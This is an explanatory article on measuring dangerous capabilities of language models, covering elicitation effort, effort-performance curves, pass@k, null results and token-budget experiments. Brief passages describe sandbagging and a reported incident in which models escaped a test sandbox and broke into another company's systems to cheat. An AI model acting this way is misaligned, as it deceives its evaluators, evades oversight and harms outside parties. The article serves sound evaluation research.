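# Ease of elicitation and peak performance in dangerous-capability evaluations of language models

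## What these evaluations measure, and why one score mixes two quantities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can perform, or help a person perform, tasks that could lead to severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or making a pathogen. Developers, government institutes and independent testers run these evaluations, mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. The forerunners listed in *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such testing, include a proposal by Shevlane and colleagues for evaluating extreme risks. They also include the tests that Phuong and colleagues developed from that proposal, which cover cyberattack, self-proliferation (a model's ability to spread copies of itself) and self-reasoning. Under the definition in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and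 International Studies, even an impressive capability is dangerous only if it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm. How much it weakens that constraint depends on who is using the model.

Testers often report the result as one number, the share of tasks that a model solved. Suppose two models take the same test of 100 hacking tasks, and the testers stop each model once it has used 2 million tokens on a task. (A token is a fragment of text, often a short word, and is the usual unit for measuring how much computing a model does while it works.) Both models score 40. Model A solves its 40 tasks within 200,000 tokens each and makes no progress on the other 60. Model B solves 10 tasks within 200,000 tokens and 25 within 1 million, and it is still solving new ones when the testers stop it. A criminal with little money would get more out of Model A, but an intelligence agency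 that could pay for fifty times as much computing might get far more out of Model B.

These figures are invented, but real models do differ in this way. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the security company Irregular ran some of their private hacking tests with much larger token budgets than usual. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, older models gained less from the extra tokens, while models released around November 2025 kept improving. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

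*Ease* is how little effort of a given kind a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Model A needs 200,000 tokens a task to reach forty tasks, and Model B needs up to 2 million, so Model A is easier to elicit at that level. The *observed peak* is the highest performance testers found with the effort they tried, which is 40 for both models. The *ceiling* is the highest performance that this kind of effort could produce. Model A's ceiling is probably close to 40. Model B's is almost certainly higher, but the test can't show how much higher. AISI's *More compute, more capability* points out that a score taken while performance is still climbing is only a lower bound on the ceiling. An effort-performance curve shows both ease and the observed peak, while a single score is one point on that curve.

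Evaluations usually don't show a model's peak performance. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on simulated networks in April 2026, it capped each run at 100 million tokens and expected that more tokens would have brought further gains. A month later, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's suite of narrower hacking tasks with only 2.5 million tokens, so the suite was too easy to show the limits of their ability.

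McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* why both quantities are useful. Performance at large compute budgets indicates what well-resourced actors could achieve, and performance at small budgets indicates how accessible the same capability is to people with few resources.

### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

A test registers only what a model does, and testers have to infer from that what it can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) calls the possession of a capability competence and its successful display performance. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists these techniques:

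- prompts that encourage the model to think strategically or to break a task into parts
- access to outside tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet
- generating several candidate answers and choosing the best
- an agent scaffold, meaning software that runs the model through repeated rounds of acting, checking and revising
- several copies of the model that criticise one another's work or debate it

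None of these techniques changes the model itself, but AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. Two laboratories can therefore test the same model on the same tasks and report very different scores, each correct for the elicitation that laboratory used.

Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, warns against overfitting. Testers overfit when they tune their prompts so closely to particular questions that scores rise only on those questions. The guidance recommends tuning on one part of the questions and holding back another part, typically 20–30%, for the final measurement.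 It also says that elicitation need not aim for a model's upper limit. A tester who wants to know how a model performs in ordinary use should elicit it only to that level. Testers therefore have to choose how hard to push a model before they measure it, and readers need to know that choice to interpret the score.

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the performance an evaluation measured and the performance better elicitation would have produced. AISI's March 2026 work describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. An evaluation limited to 2 million tokens would have a gap of 25 percentage points relative to one that allowed 50 million. The gap could be larger or smaller relative to another improvement, such as retraining the model, so a figure for it means little unless the better elicitation is specified.

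METR (2024), a non-profit organisation that tests how well models act on their own, suggested that evaluators add a safety margin to their results to allow for the gap. The margin would cover improvements in performance that the developer might make before the next round of tests, or that malicious outsiders might make, especially if they had stolen the model. It is hard to say how large the margin should be, because evaluators can measure the gap only by closing part of it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests in general cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It called for more reliable elicitation methods and efficient ways to infer abilities that testers struggle to bring out.

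### Four kinds of effort

Effort is whatever someone spends on elicitation, and it means nothing without a unit. Four kinds matter for dangerous capabilities.

The example of Models A and B concerns computing at run time, which testers measure in tokens, attempts or money. More of it lets a model work longer on a problem or make more separate attempts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the gains depend on the task and on how the model searches for answers and checks them, so doubling the budget may improve results greatly or not at all.

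Getting past safeguards takes separate effort, naturally measured in attempts and hours of expert work. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that make harmful use harder without necessarily removing the capability. The International Network asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off during a test and to justify the choice. A test with safeguards off shows what the model can do for someone who has already got past them. If safeguards are on, a low score may reflect weak ability or strong refusals.

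Changing the model's weights means retraining it. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they encode the model's abilities. Testers measure this effort in training steps, examples or money. Unlike the others, it requires access to the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but an outsider would have to steal a closed model's weights or use whatever retraining service the developer sells.

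The human user's skill is the hardest to quantify. Testers usually approximate it by recruiting people with a known level of training and recording how long they work. According to AISI's protocol, malicious actors differ in their technical ability to apply elicitation techniques, in the expertise needed to write good prompts and judge the answers, and in their access to computing. A beginner and a trained biologist may ask the same model the same question and get very different amounts of usable help, because only the biologist can tell a good answer from a plausible mistake.

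A model can be easy to elicit by one of these measures and hard by another because each kind of effort removes a different obstacle. Extra tokens do little against a firm refusal, but retraining may remove it with little effort. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that "do not refuse" is a simple rule that a model learns from very few examples. The post also notes that training on human demonstrations can fail to bring out a capability if testers can obtain only a handful of them. An open-weight model with strong safeguards could therefore be hard to exploit by prompting and easy to exploit by retraining. If it also had little knowledge of the subject, retraining would make it comply long before it made it useful. The human skill required varies independently of the other measures. A hacking agent that does the whole job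 may use tens of millions of tokens and require almost nothing of its user, whereas a model that gives laboratory advice in a few thousand tokens still leaves the user to obtain the materials and do the work.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compared open-weight models with their safeguards in place to versions with the safeguards removed. The difference in dangerous capability grew with model size in both families studied, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5. If the pattern holds more widely, tests that leave safeguards on will understate the dangerous capabilities of large open-weight models more than those of small ones. Two families are weak evidence for a wider pattern, and the models had only limited safeguards.

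### Propensity and reliability

Propensity is what a model tends to do unprompted. It can be confused with ease of elicitation because people use similar words for a model that readily does harm and one that readily yields to a harmful request. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) define a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and propensities as its behavioural tendencies. Their example is a model that knows how to instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon but refrains. Ease belongs with capability because it concerns how much effort someone who wants a result would need to get it from the model.

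OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026, models in an internal hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The attack demonstrated capability, but no outsider had worked to elicit it, so its occurrence was a matter of propensity rather than ease of elicitation. *PropensityBench* (2025), which gave models dangerous tools and put them under pressure, found that general capability was largely unrelated to propensity, so a measurement of one is a poor guide to the other.

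A trained refusal is both a propensity and the obstacle that effort against safeguards has to overcome. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* deliberately multiplies a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by its score on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. A model that answers 10% of the dangerous questions and scores 80% on the harmless ones gets 8%, and so does a model that answers 80% and scores 10%. The product is a fair estimate of what a casual user would get from either model, but for someone able to remove refusals, the first model is at 80% and the second at 10%. Traits with no bearing on safety can also distort scores. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that differences in propensities such as risk aversion led to predictable differences in task performance between systems with similar capabilities.

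Reliability is how often a model succeeds on a task that it can solve at least sometimes. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on a study of 14 models, notes that two models with identical accuracy can fail in different ways, one always on the same tasks and the other unpredictably. Suppose two models each score 50% with one attempt per task. One solves the same half of the tasks every time, and the other has a 50% chance on every task. If both get ten independent attempts at each task and a means of recognising success, the consistent model stays at 50%, while the erratic one solves a given task with probability 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 99.9%. Testers who allow only one attempt can therefore miss an unreliable model's high peak performance. Low reliability protects less than it appears to when an attacker can fail without consequence, and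 more when a failed attempt would raise the alarm.

Reliability can also improve while ease stays the same. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models were more consistent than older ones on the questions they could solve, but did not use significantly fewer tokens per solution.

### Elicitation against people and elicitation against surprises

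Every score so far has been a lower bound, since more effort might have raised it. Redwood Research instead defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that yields an *upper* bound on the harm a model will do in a particular deployment. The two views are compatible once the actor is specified. The score a strong team of testers reaches with a given effort is a lower bound on the model's peak performance and a rough upper bound on what a weaker adversary could reach with less effort.

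The post separates two purposes that elicitation can serve. *Human-bounding elicitation* sets an upper bound on what a human adversary could get by modifying the model or working with it. The testers stand in for the adversary, and the bound holds if they are at least as capable. Redwood Research gives the example of a team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably more capable than the lone terrorists it represents. But such a team is not more capable than everyone who works on open models, and methods improve after the test. The post therefore limits its argument to deployments in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed, and suggests repeating the evaluation as methods advance.

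*Generalization-bounding elicitation* sets an upper bound on the dangerous behaviour that some input in deployment might unlock but the test did not bring out. This behaviour can occur without a human adversary. The main worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly in tests to appear safer than it is. Testers may use the same tools as before, including prompting and retraining, but they now use them to simulate the model's worst behaviour.

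Ease concerns human-bounding elicitation. It measures how much effort a person must spend to get dangerous behaviour from a model, so it does not apply when an ordinary input triggers that behaviour by accident. Measuring ease extends Redwood Research's comparison between testers and adversaries from one level of effort to many. A bound set by 100 contractors covers a lone terrorist, but it does not show whether he would need the work of ninety of them or of one. Sandbagging can still distort the measurement, since a model that hides an ability from its testers will look both harder to exploit and less capable than it is.

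## Theory: reading ease and peak from a curve

An effort-performance curve plots a model's performance against effort, measured in one stated unit such as tokens per task, with everything else about the test held fixed. P(e) is the share of tasks the model solves with effort e. Testers can get the whole curve up to a high effort limit from one set of runs by letting each run continue to that limit and recording how much effort each task had taken when the model first solved it.

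Five measures summarise such a curve:

- *Threshold effort* is the smallest e for which P(e) ≥ t, where t is a fixed level of performance. If no tested effort is enough, testers record "not reached".
- *Observed peak* is the largest value of P(e) for any e up to E, the greatest effort tested.
- *Fitted ceiling*, M, is the level at which a formula fitted to the measured points flattens out.
- *Half-maximal effort*, h, is the effort at which that formula gives M/2.
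- *Area under the curve* is the sum of performance over a range of efforts, ∫P(e)de. Dividing it by the width of the range gives the average performance over that range.

Testers can find the threshold effort and the observed peak from the measured points alone, but the fitted ceiling and the half-maximal effort also depend on the formula they choose.

Pharmacology makes the same distinction. A dose-response curve relates the concentration of a substance to the size of its biological effect, and *Algebraic study of receptor-ligand systems* (Sta, Adamer and Molina-Paris, 2022) describes the curve with two quantities. The amplitude is the difference between the largest and smallest response, and measures *efficacy*, or how large the effect can get. The EC₅₀ is the concentration that produces half of the amplitude, and measures *potency*, or how small a dose works. A painkiller can be potent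 but have low efficacy if a tiny dose has an effect but no dose relieves severe pain.

In elicitation, effort takes the place of dose, ease corresponds to potency, and the ceiling corresponds to efficacy. The analogy is loose because a laboratory can usually raise the dose until the response levels off, whereas people who test AI models often run out of money while performance is still climbing.

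### Two curves that cross

Two invented models, again called A and B but with new figures, both follow the formula P(e) = M·e/(e + h), where e is measured in millions of tokens per task. This is the simplest version of the Emax model from pharmacology. Performance rises quickly at first, reaches M/2 when e equals h, and then flattens towards M. Model A has M = 0.40 and h = 1, while model B has M = 0.90 and h = 20.

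| Tokens per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 4% |
| 10 million | 36% | 30% |
| 14.2 million | 37% | 37% |
| 100 million | 40% | 75% |

A test that stopped at 10 million tokens would rank A as more capable, and one that ran to 100 million would put B far ahead. Both rankings would be correct for their budgets, because the curves cross at 14.2 million.

Solving the formula for e gives the threshold effort, e = t·h/(M − t), which exists only if t is below M. Model A reaches 30% with 3 million tokens, and Model B needs 10 million. Model A never reaches 50%, and Model B needs 25 million tokens to do so. If solving 30% of these tasks were enough to cause serious harm, A would be the more worrying model because people with small budgets could reach that level, but if serious harm required 50%, only B would be a concern.

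Half-maximal effort overstates how much easier A is to elicit than B, because it compares them at different levels of performance. A needs 1 million tokens to reach 20%, half its peak, while B needs 20 million to reach 45%, half its own. That is a twentyfold difference, but B needs only 5.7 million tokens to reach 20%, so A is about six times easier to elicit at that level. At 30% A is about three times easier, and above 40% the two can't be compared because A never reaches that level.

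The measure can even move in the wrong direction. Suppose the developer improves Model A so that M rises to 0.90 and h to 2. The new version solves more tasks at every budget, and it reaches 30% with 1 million tokens instead of 3 million. It has become easier to misuse, yet its half-maximal effort has doubled, because half of the new ceiling is a much higher success rate than half of the old one.

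Pharmacologists avoid this mistake by reading the EC₅₀ together with the amplitude. For questions of risk, a fixed threshold is safer because it compares every model at the same level, and testers can choose a level that corresponds to a real harm. A and B rank in opposite orders at thresholds of 30% and 50%, so testers who chose the threshold after seeing the results could favour either model. They should therefore fix several levels in advance.

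The area under the curve again mixes ease and peak, in proportions that depend on the scale of the horizontal axis. On a linear scale from 1 million to 100 million tokens, A averages 38% and B 58%. On a logarithmic scale, which gives each tenfold increase in effort the same width, both average 34%, so two models with very different risks get the same score. The logarithmic scale gives small budgets more weight, so a tester who reports an area is judging, perhaps unintentionally, which attackers matter.

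### How far to trust a fitted ceiling

Suppose testers had stopped testing Model B at 10 million tokens, where it solves 30% of tasks. A curve with M = 0.60 and h = 10 also passes through that point. Below 10 million tokens, it never differs from B's true curve by more than about two percentage points, which is less than the sampling error in a test of 100 tasks. The data would therefore fit a ceiling of 60% about as well as one of 90%. The two curves separate clearly only above 10 million tokens, where the testers would have no data.

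The choice of formula adds a further error. Sta and colleagues warn that fitting a curve can introduce strong biases, because the analyst assumes its shape before estimating anything. Some dose-response data require an asymmetrical curve, and others a bell-shaped one, where a higher dose produces a smaller effect. The curve for elicitation could also be bell-shaped, for example if extra retraining damaged a model's other abilities, and a formula that only rises would then hide the decline. Reporting the observed peak and the effort used to reach it is less ambitious than estimating a ceiling from a fitted curve, but it doesn't require a guess about the untested part of the curve.

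A single score constrains the curve even less. If testers know only that a model solved 30% of tasks with 10 million tokens, every pair of values on the line M = 0.30 + 0.03h fits, where h is in millions of tokens. The model could have a ceiling of 33% and a half-maximal effort of 1 million tokens, or a ceiling of 90% and a half-maximal effort of 20 million.

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found a similar problem in measured curves. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector, a list of numbers representing a trait, to the model's internal activations as it writes. The dose is the number that multiplies the vector. Pinto varied the dose in six open-weight models in two settings, ordinary chat and an agent with tools. Earlier work, including Pinto's own, had summarised the difference between the settings as the ratio of steering's effect in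 the agent to its effect in chat at a single dose.

That ratio did not identify potency and efficacy. It was 1.0021 for Llama-3.1-8B at a dose of 9 and 1.0402 for Qwen2.5-7B at a dose of 53, so steering seemed to work about as well in the agent as in chat for both models. But the full curves moved in opposite directions. Llama's half-maximal dose was 1.013 higher in the agent than in chat, which made Llama harder to steer there, while Qwen's was 12.368 lower. Each model has its own dose scale, so only the directions are comparable. In all five cases that Pinto could score, the ratio was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others.

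Comparing areas did not give a clear answer either. In the same Llama data, the ratio of areas was 0.966, which would mean that steering was weaker in the agent, but the ratio at the highest dose was 1.108, which would mean that it was stronger.

This study, by one independent author, tested steering rather than dangerous capabilities. The contrast between Llama and Qwen depends on a single upward shift, which Pinto could no longer distinguish from zero under a stricter rule for excluding high doses. Regardless of these data, a single measurement cannot determine both ease of elicitation and peak performance.

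### Repeated attempts

When effort consists of repeated attempts, researchers call the curve pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, it fails all k of them with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For a set of tasks, testers calculate this for each task and take the average.

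That average can again hide how success is spread over the tasks. Suppose one model solves each task in a test 2% of the time, while another solves half of the tasks 4% of the time each and never solves the rest. Both score 2% with one attempt per task. With ten attempts they score 18% and 17%, a gap that few tests would detect. With 100 attempts the first model reaches about 87% and the second about 49%, close to its ceiling of 50%.

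The formula would also predict 87% for the second model if applied to its average success rate of 2%. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) explains the error by Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of curved functions. Calculating pass@k from the mean success rate can overstate it when tasks differ in difficulty.

Real models that score the same on one attempt can also score differently over many. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models without jailbreaking them. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when only the model's single most predictable answer counted. After 10,000 samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. Phi-4 went from 1.0% to 27.1%. These figures measure compliance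 rather than dangerous capability.

The tasks with very low success rates determine how the curve behaves at large k. On any single task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Over a whole test, researchers have often found a much slower decline that follows a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed the exponential pattern on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts, and showed that the two patterns are compatible if enough tasks have success rates close to zero. The model soon solves the easy tasks, and progress then depends on a long tail of hard ones. One model, Llama 3 8B, had no such tail and did not follow a power law overall. Attackers got past its refusals on every prompt within the number of attempts allowed.

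In the notation of *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is proportional to k⁻ᵅ when k is large, where α depends on how many tasks have success rates near zero. If α is 0.3, ten times as many attempts cut the unsolved share in half, and a thousand times as many cut it to an eighth. The solved share keeps rising, but so slowly that a tester could easily think it had reached its ceiling.

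Small tests reveal little about this tail. A task that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts will almost always look impossible after 100. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that the standard estimator needs at least k attempts at each task. If a model has succeeded s times in b attempts, the estimator is

1 − C(b − s, k)/C(b, k),

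where C(b, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from b. It gives the probability that a random selection of k of the recorded attempts would include a success. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives an estimate of 50% for pass@5.

For larger k, testers have to extrapolate. The most common method fits a straight line to the scores at small k on logarithmic axes. This assumes a power law, which usually holds only at large k, so a line fitted to a few attempts may have the wrong slope. Kazdan and colleagues instead estimated how success rates vary between tasks, and they spent more attempts on the hardest ones. Their predictions were closer than those of older methods to results from 10,000 attempts per problem.

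This analysis assumes that each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. The assumption fails when a model reflects on its mistakes, an agent repairs code after reading an error message, or an attacker rewrites a prompt after each refusal. Later attempts may then succeed far more often than the first, in which case pass@k calculated from independent attempts would understate what the model, agent, or attacker can achieve.

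### What a null result shows

Suppose a model fails all n trials of a test. If its true success rate is p, the chance of that outcome is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this to red teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. If 520 trials produce no harmful outputs, the upper bound on the rate of harmful output is 0.57%. If 2,100 trials produce none, it is 0.14%. A model that produced harmful output once in 1,000 trials would have a 59% chance of producing none in 520 trials and a 12% chance of producing none in 2,100.

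The bound applies only to the effort allowed in each trial. At 20,000 tokens per task, Model B from the earlier example solves 0.09% of tasks, so it has about a 63% chance of solving none of 520. If it solves none, its testers could correctly report an upper bound of 0.57% for 20,000 tokens, although the model solves 75% of tasks with 100 million. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. A model that succeeds on 0.57% of attempts at every task has a 44% chance of solving a given task at least once in 100 attempts.

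Similar trials provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur calculates that if the prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, a test is only as informative as one with about 29% as many independent prompts.

Unreached thresholds need similar caution. Model B reaches 80% with 160 million tokens and never reaches 95%. If testers stop at 100 million, they will record "not reached" for both levels, and the record won't show that more tokens would have been enough for 80% but not for 95%. "Not reached within 100 million tokens" means only that the threshold effort is greater than 100 million. The effort may still be finite, and testers should not average it in as exactly 100 million.

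Leaving out the unsolved tasks would be worse. Suppose a model needs 1, 4 and 10 million tokens to solve three tasks and fails to solve two others within 100 million. The average for the solved tasks is 5 million, which understates how many tokens the whole set requires. The median for all five is 10 million, no matter how many tokens beyond 100 million the two unsolved tasks would need.

#### The evidential ceiling

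Kaur also asks how much a clean result can change a reasonable person's mind. The *evidential ceiling* of an evaluation is the largest factor by which one result can shift belief, given a fixed testing budget. It is unrelated to the ceiling on a model's performance.

The calculation compares two hypotheses, that the model produces harm at a high rate p₁ or at an acceptable rate p₀. A clean result, meaning n trials without harm, multiplies the odds of the high rate by [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ. With 520 trials and rates of 1% and 0.5%, that factor is about 0.07, which lowers the probability of the high rate from 50% to about 7%. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is 0.77, and the probability falls only to about 43%. A clean result is therefore strong evidence when the harm is common but weak evidence when it is rare. If a test can have at most 100,000 independent trials and the acceptable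 rate is half the high one, a clean result cannot halve the odds of any high rate below about 1.4 in 100,000.

Stronger elicitation provides evidence more efficiently than more trials do. If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 10% of acceptable ones, a campaign that finds nothing lowers the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If prompts from a fixed set instead elicit harm from a dangerous model once in 1,000 trials, and from an acceptable one half as often, roughly 4,400 prompts with no harmful response would be needed to provide the same evidence. The whole campaign counts as one trial because a skilled tester chooses each prompt in light of the last answer, so counting 100 of its prompts as 100 independent trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

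The rates in this example are illustrative. To measure the first one, testers need a positive control, a model already known to have the capability, on which they can check how often their methods elicit it. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the rate. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a null result means that the model lacks the capability or that the testers failed to elicit it. Even with it, sandbagging would make a null result weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

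No number of failed trials can show that a model lacks a capability under every possible form of elicitation. A single reproducible success is strong evidence that the capability exists, but a run of failures is weak evidence against it when even a capable model would rarely succeed under the methods used. Failures are stronger evidence when the testers reliably succeed on the positive control, but they still only suggest that methods no better than theirs would fail.

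### Forecasting beyond the effort tested

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict what would happen at higher levels of effort than they tested. They measured effort as the number of different queries users put to a model. For each query, they estimated an *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model would show the target behaviour in response. Many queries that seem to fail have a small but non-zero probability, so a test with no successes can still show how close the best queries came.

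The method begins by converting each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The researchers take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates them to S(ψ), the share of queries with a score above ψ:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The highest score among n queries should be about the score that one query in n exceeds. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the forecast, ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which the researchers convert back into a probability. They could use this method to estimate from 1,000 tested queries how successful the best of 100,000 would be.

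Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for harmful chemical and biological information, using several versions of Anthropic's Claude models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the most successful of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were. Forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, missed by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also gave underestimates, the more dangerous kind of error, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Most of these experiments measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword rather than of a complete and useful answer.

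The forecasts depend on several assumptions. The highest scores must behave like the extremes of a Gumbel distribution, a standard statistical model of maximum values, because otherwise the line would bend. The test must contain enough queries to reach the range of scores where this pattern holds. Later queries must come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and users must not adapt their queries to the model's answers. The researchers checked forecasts for at most a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. They expected the method to work at larger scales but had no data to confirm it.

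A later test in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) used real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Such errors can come from a tail that doesn't follow a straight line, or from a rare kind of prompt that the test happens to lack. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a test of 1 million prompts will probably contain none, so a line fitted to that test won't account for the 100 or so that will appear among 10 billion prompts in actual use.

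This weakness is serious for dangerous capabilities, because a determined adversary looks for the kinds of prompt that testers have missed. Forecasts of this type are more credible for large numbers of ordinary users than for a skilled attacker who learns from each failure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which estimates how often prompts from a specified distribution lead to severe responses, claims accuracy only over the range of probabilities that its researchers could check by direct sampling. A forecast based on one kind of effort also can't be extended to another. A line fitted to the results of 1,000 queries may predict the results of 100,000, but not what the model would do after an adversary retrained it.

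## Experiments that vary computing at run time

Testers can measure the effect of more computing directly instead of forecasting it. In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues at AISI did this with up to 12 models, seven benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and budgets of up to 100 million tokens per run. They wanted to know how much tests with ordinary token limits underestimate what models can do, and whether newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones.

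Only two of the seven benchmarks test a dangerous capability. One consists of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The other, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company's network. The remaining five test ordinary skills: command-line work (TerminalBench), software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro), advanced mathematics (FrontierMath), expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam) and medical questions (HealthBench). They show whether patterns in the hacking results also appear on other tasks, but a high score on them isn't evidence of danger.

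### Design of the study

On the five ordinary benchmarks, the researchers tested three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). Each model attempted each task five times with feedback and five times without. With feedback, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was correct, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. Without feedback, it was told only that its submission had been received.

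For the two hacking benchmarks, the researchers reused results from earlier AISI tests, which covered ten models on the capture-the-flag tasks and five on The Last Ones. These tests also had five runs per task but always included feedback. Feedback is realistic for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked, but less realistic for exam questions, since someone who already had the answers would not need the model.

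Token limits ranged from 5 million per run on Humanity's Last Exam to 50 million on the capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million on The Last Ones. A model can't process that much text at once, so the software replaced older parts of the record with the model's own summary. In the main experiment, a model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended early if it kept submitting equivalent ones. The researchers kept these methods simple so that others could reproduce them. A more elaborate scaffold might achieve better results with the same number of tokens.

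### Curves and the test for a plateau

For each run, the researchers recorded the final score, s, and the number of tokens, κ, that the model had used when it first earned that score. The run's own curve is a single step:

S(t) = 0 if t < κ, and S(t) = s if t ≥ κ

The effort-performance curve is the average of these steps over all runs. It cannot fall, because a model keeps full credit for a right answer even if it later abandons it. When the researchers scored only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse. The choice of which answer to score matters less for capture-the-flag tasks, because capturing the flag proves that the model succeeded.

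To decide whether a curve had levelled off, the researchers measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀2

Here y is performance in percentage points, and g is the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. A curve counted as having plateaued if g was below 1. Since log₁₀2 is about 0.3, a curve counted as still improving if it gained more than about 0.3 points over the last doubling of tokens.

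That gain is very small on the hacking benchmarks. Each model has 355 runs on the capture-the-flag tasks, each worth 0.28 points, so it can pass the test if two runs first succeed between 25 million and 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, five runs of 32 steps make 160 steps in total, and a model can pass by completing one extra step in one run after 50 million tokens. The test is good at detecting that a curve has not quite flattened, but a model can pass it with almost no useful improvement left.

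### What more tokens bought

All ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token cap on the capture-the-flag tasks, and AISI reports that the latest models scored higher still with more than 100 million. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The exceptions were the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have lacked the ability to get further, while Mythos Preview probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps. An earlier version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in April, was still improving at the same limit. The newer version's plateau is weak evidence about its peak performance, because a run that has finished all 32 steps can't score any more.

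The effect of extra tokens varied widely across the other benchmarks. On FrontierMath, models gained an average of 11.7 percentage points when the budget rose from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million. On Humanity's Last Exam, they gained an average of 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million. Both gains had a spread almost as large as the average, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 tasks. Going beyond the largest usual budgets added 1.3 points on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro. On HealthBench, every model's score had levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

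These gains depend heavily on the starting budget. AISI's summary of the research reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when budgets rise from 1 million to 10 million tokens. That is compatible with the tiny gains above, because the usual budgets for these benchmarks are already 7.3 million and 16 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help most when a model can search, use tools and check its work, all of which are possible in hacking tasks.

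Testers can also use the same number of tokens for one long run or several short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, one run of 5 million tokens solved 41.7% of questions on average, while ten runs of 500,000 solved 60.6%, counting a question as solved if any run got it right. On FrontierMath, splitting 10 million tokens raised the average only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and the three newest models solved fewer problems with the split. Threshold effort in tokens therefore depends on how testers divide them. The researchers did not make this comparison for hacking, so it is unclear whether an attacker with 50 million tokens would do better with one long attempt or ten short ones.

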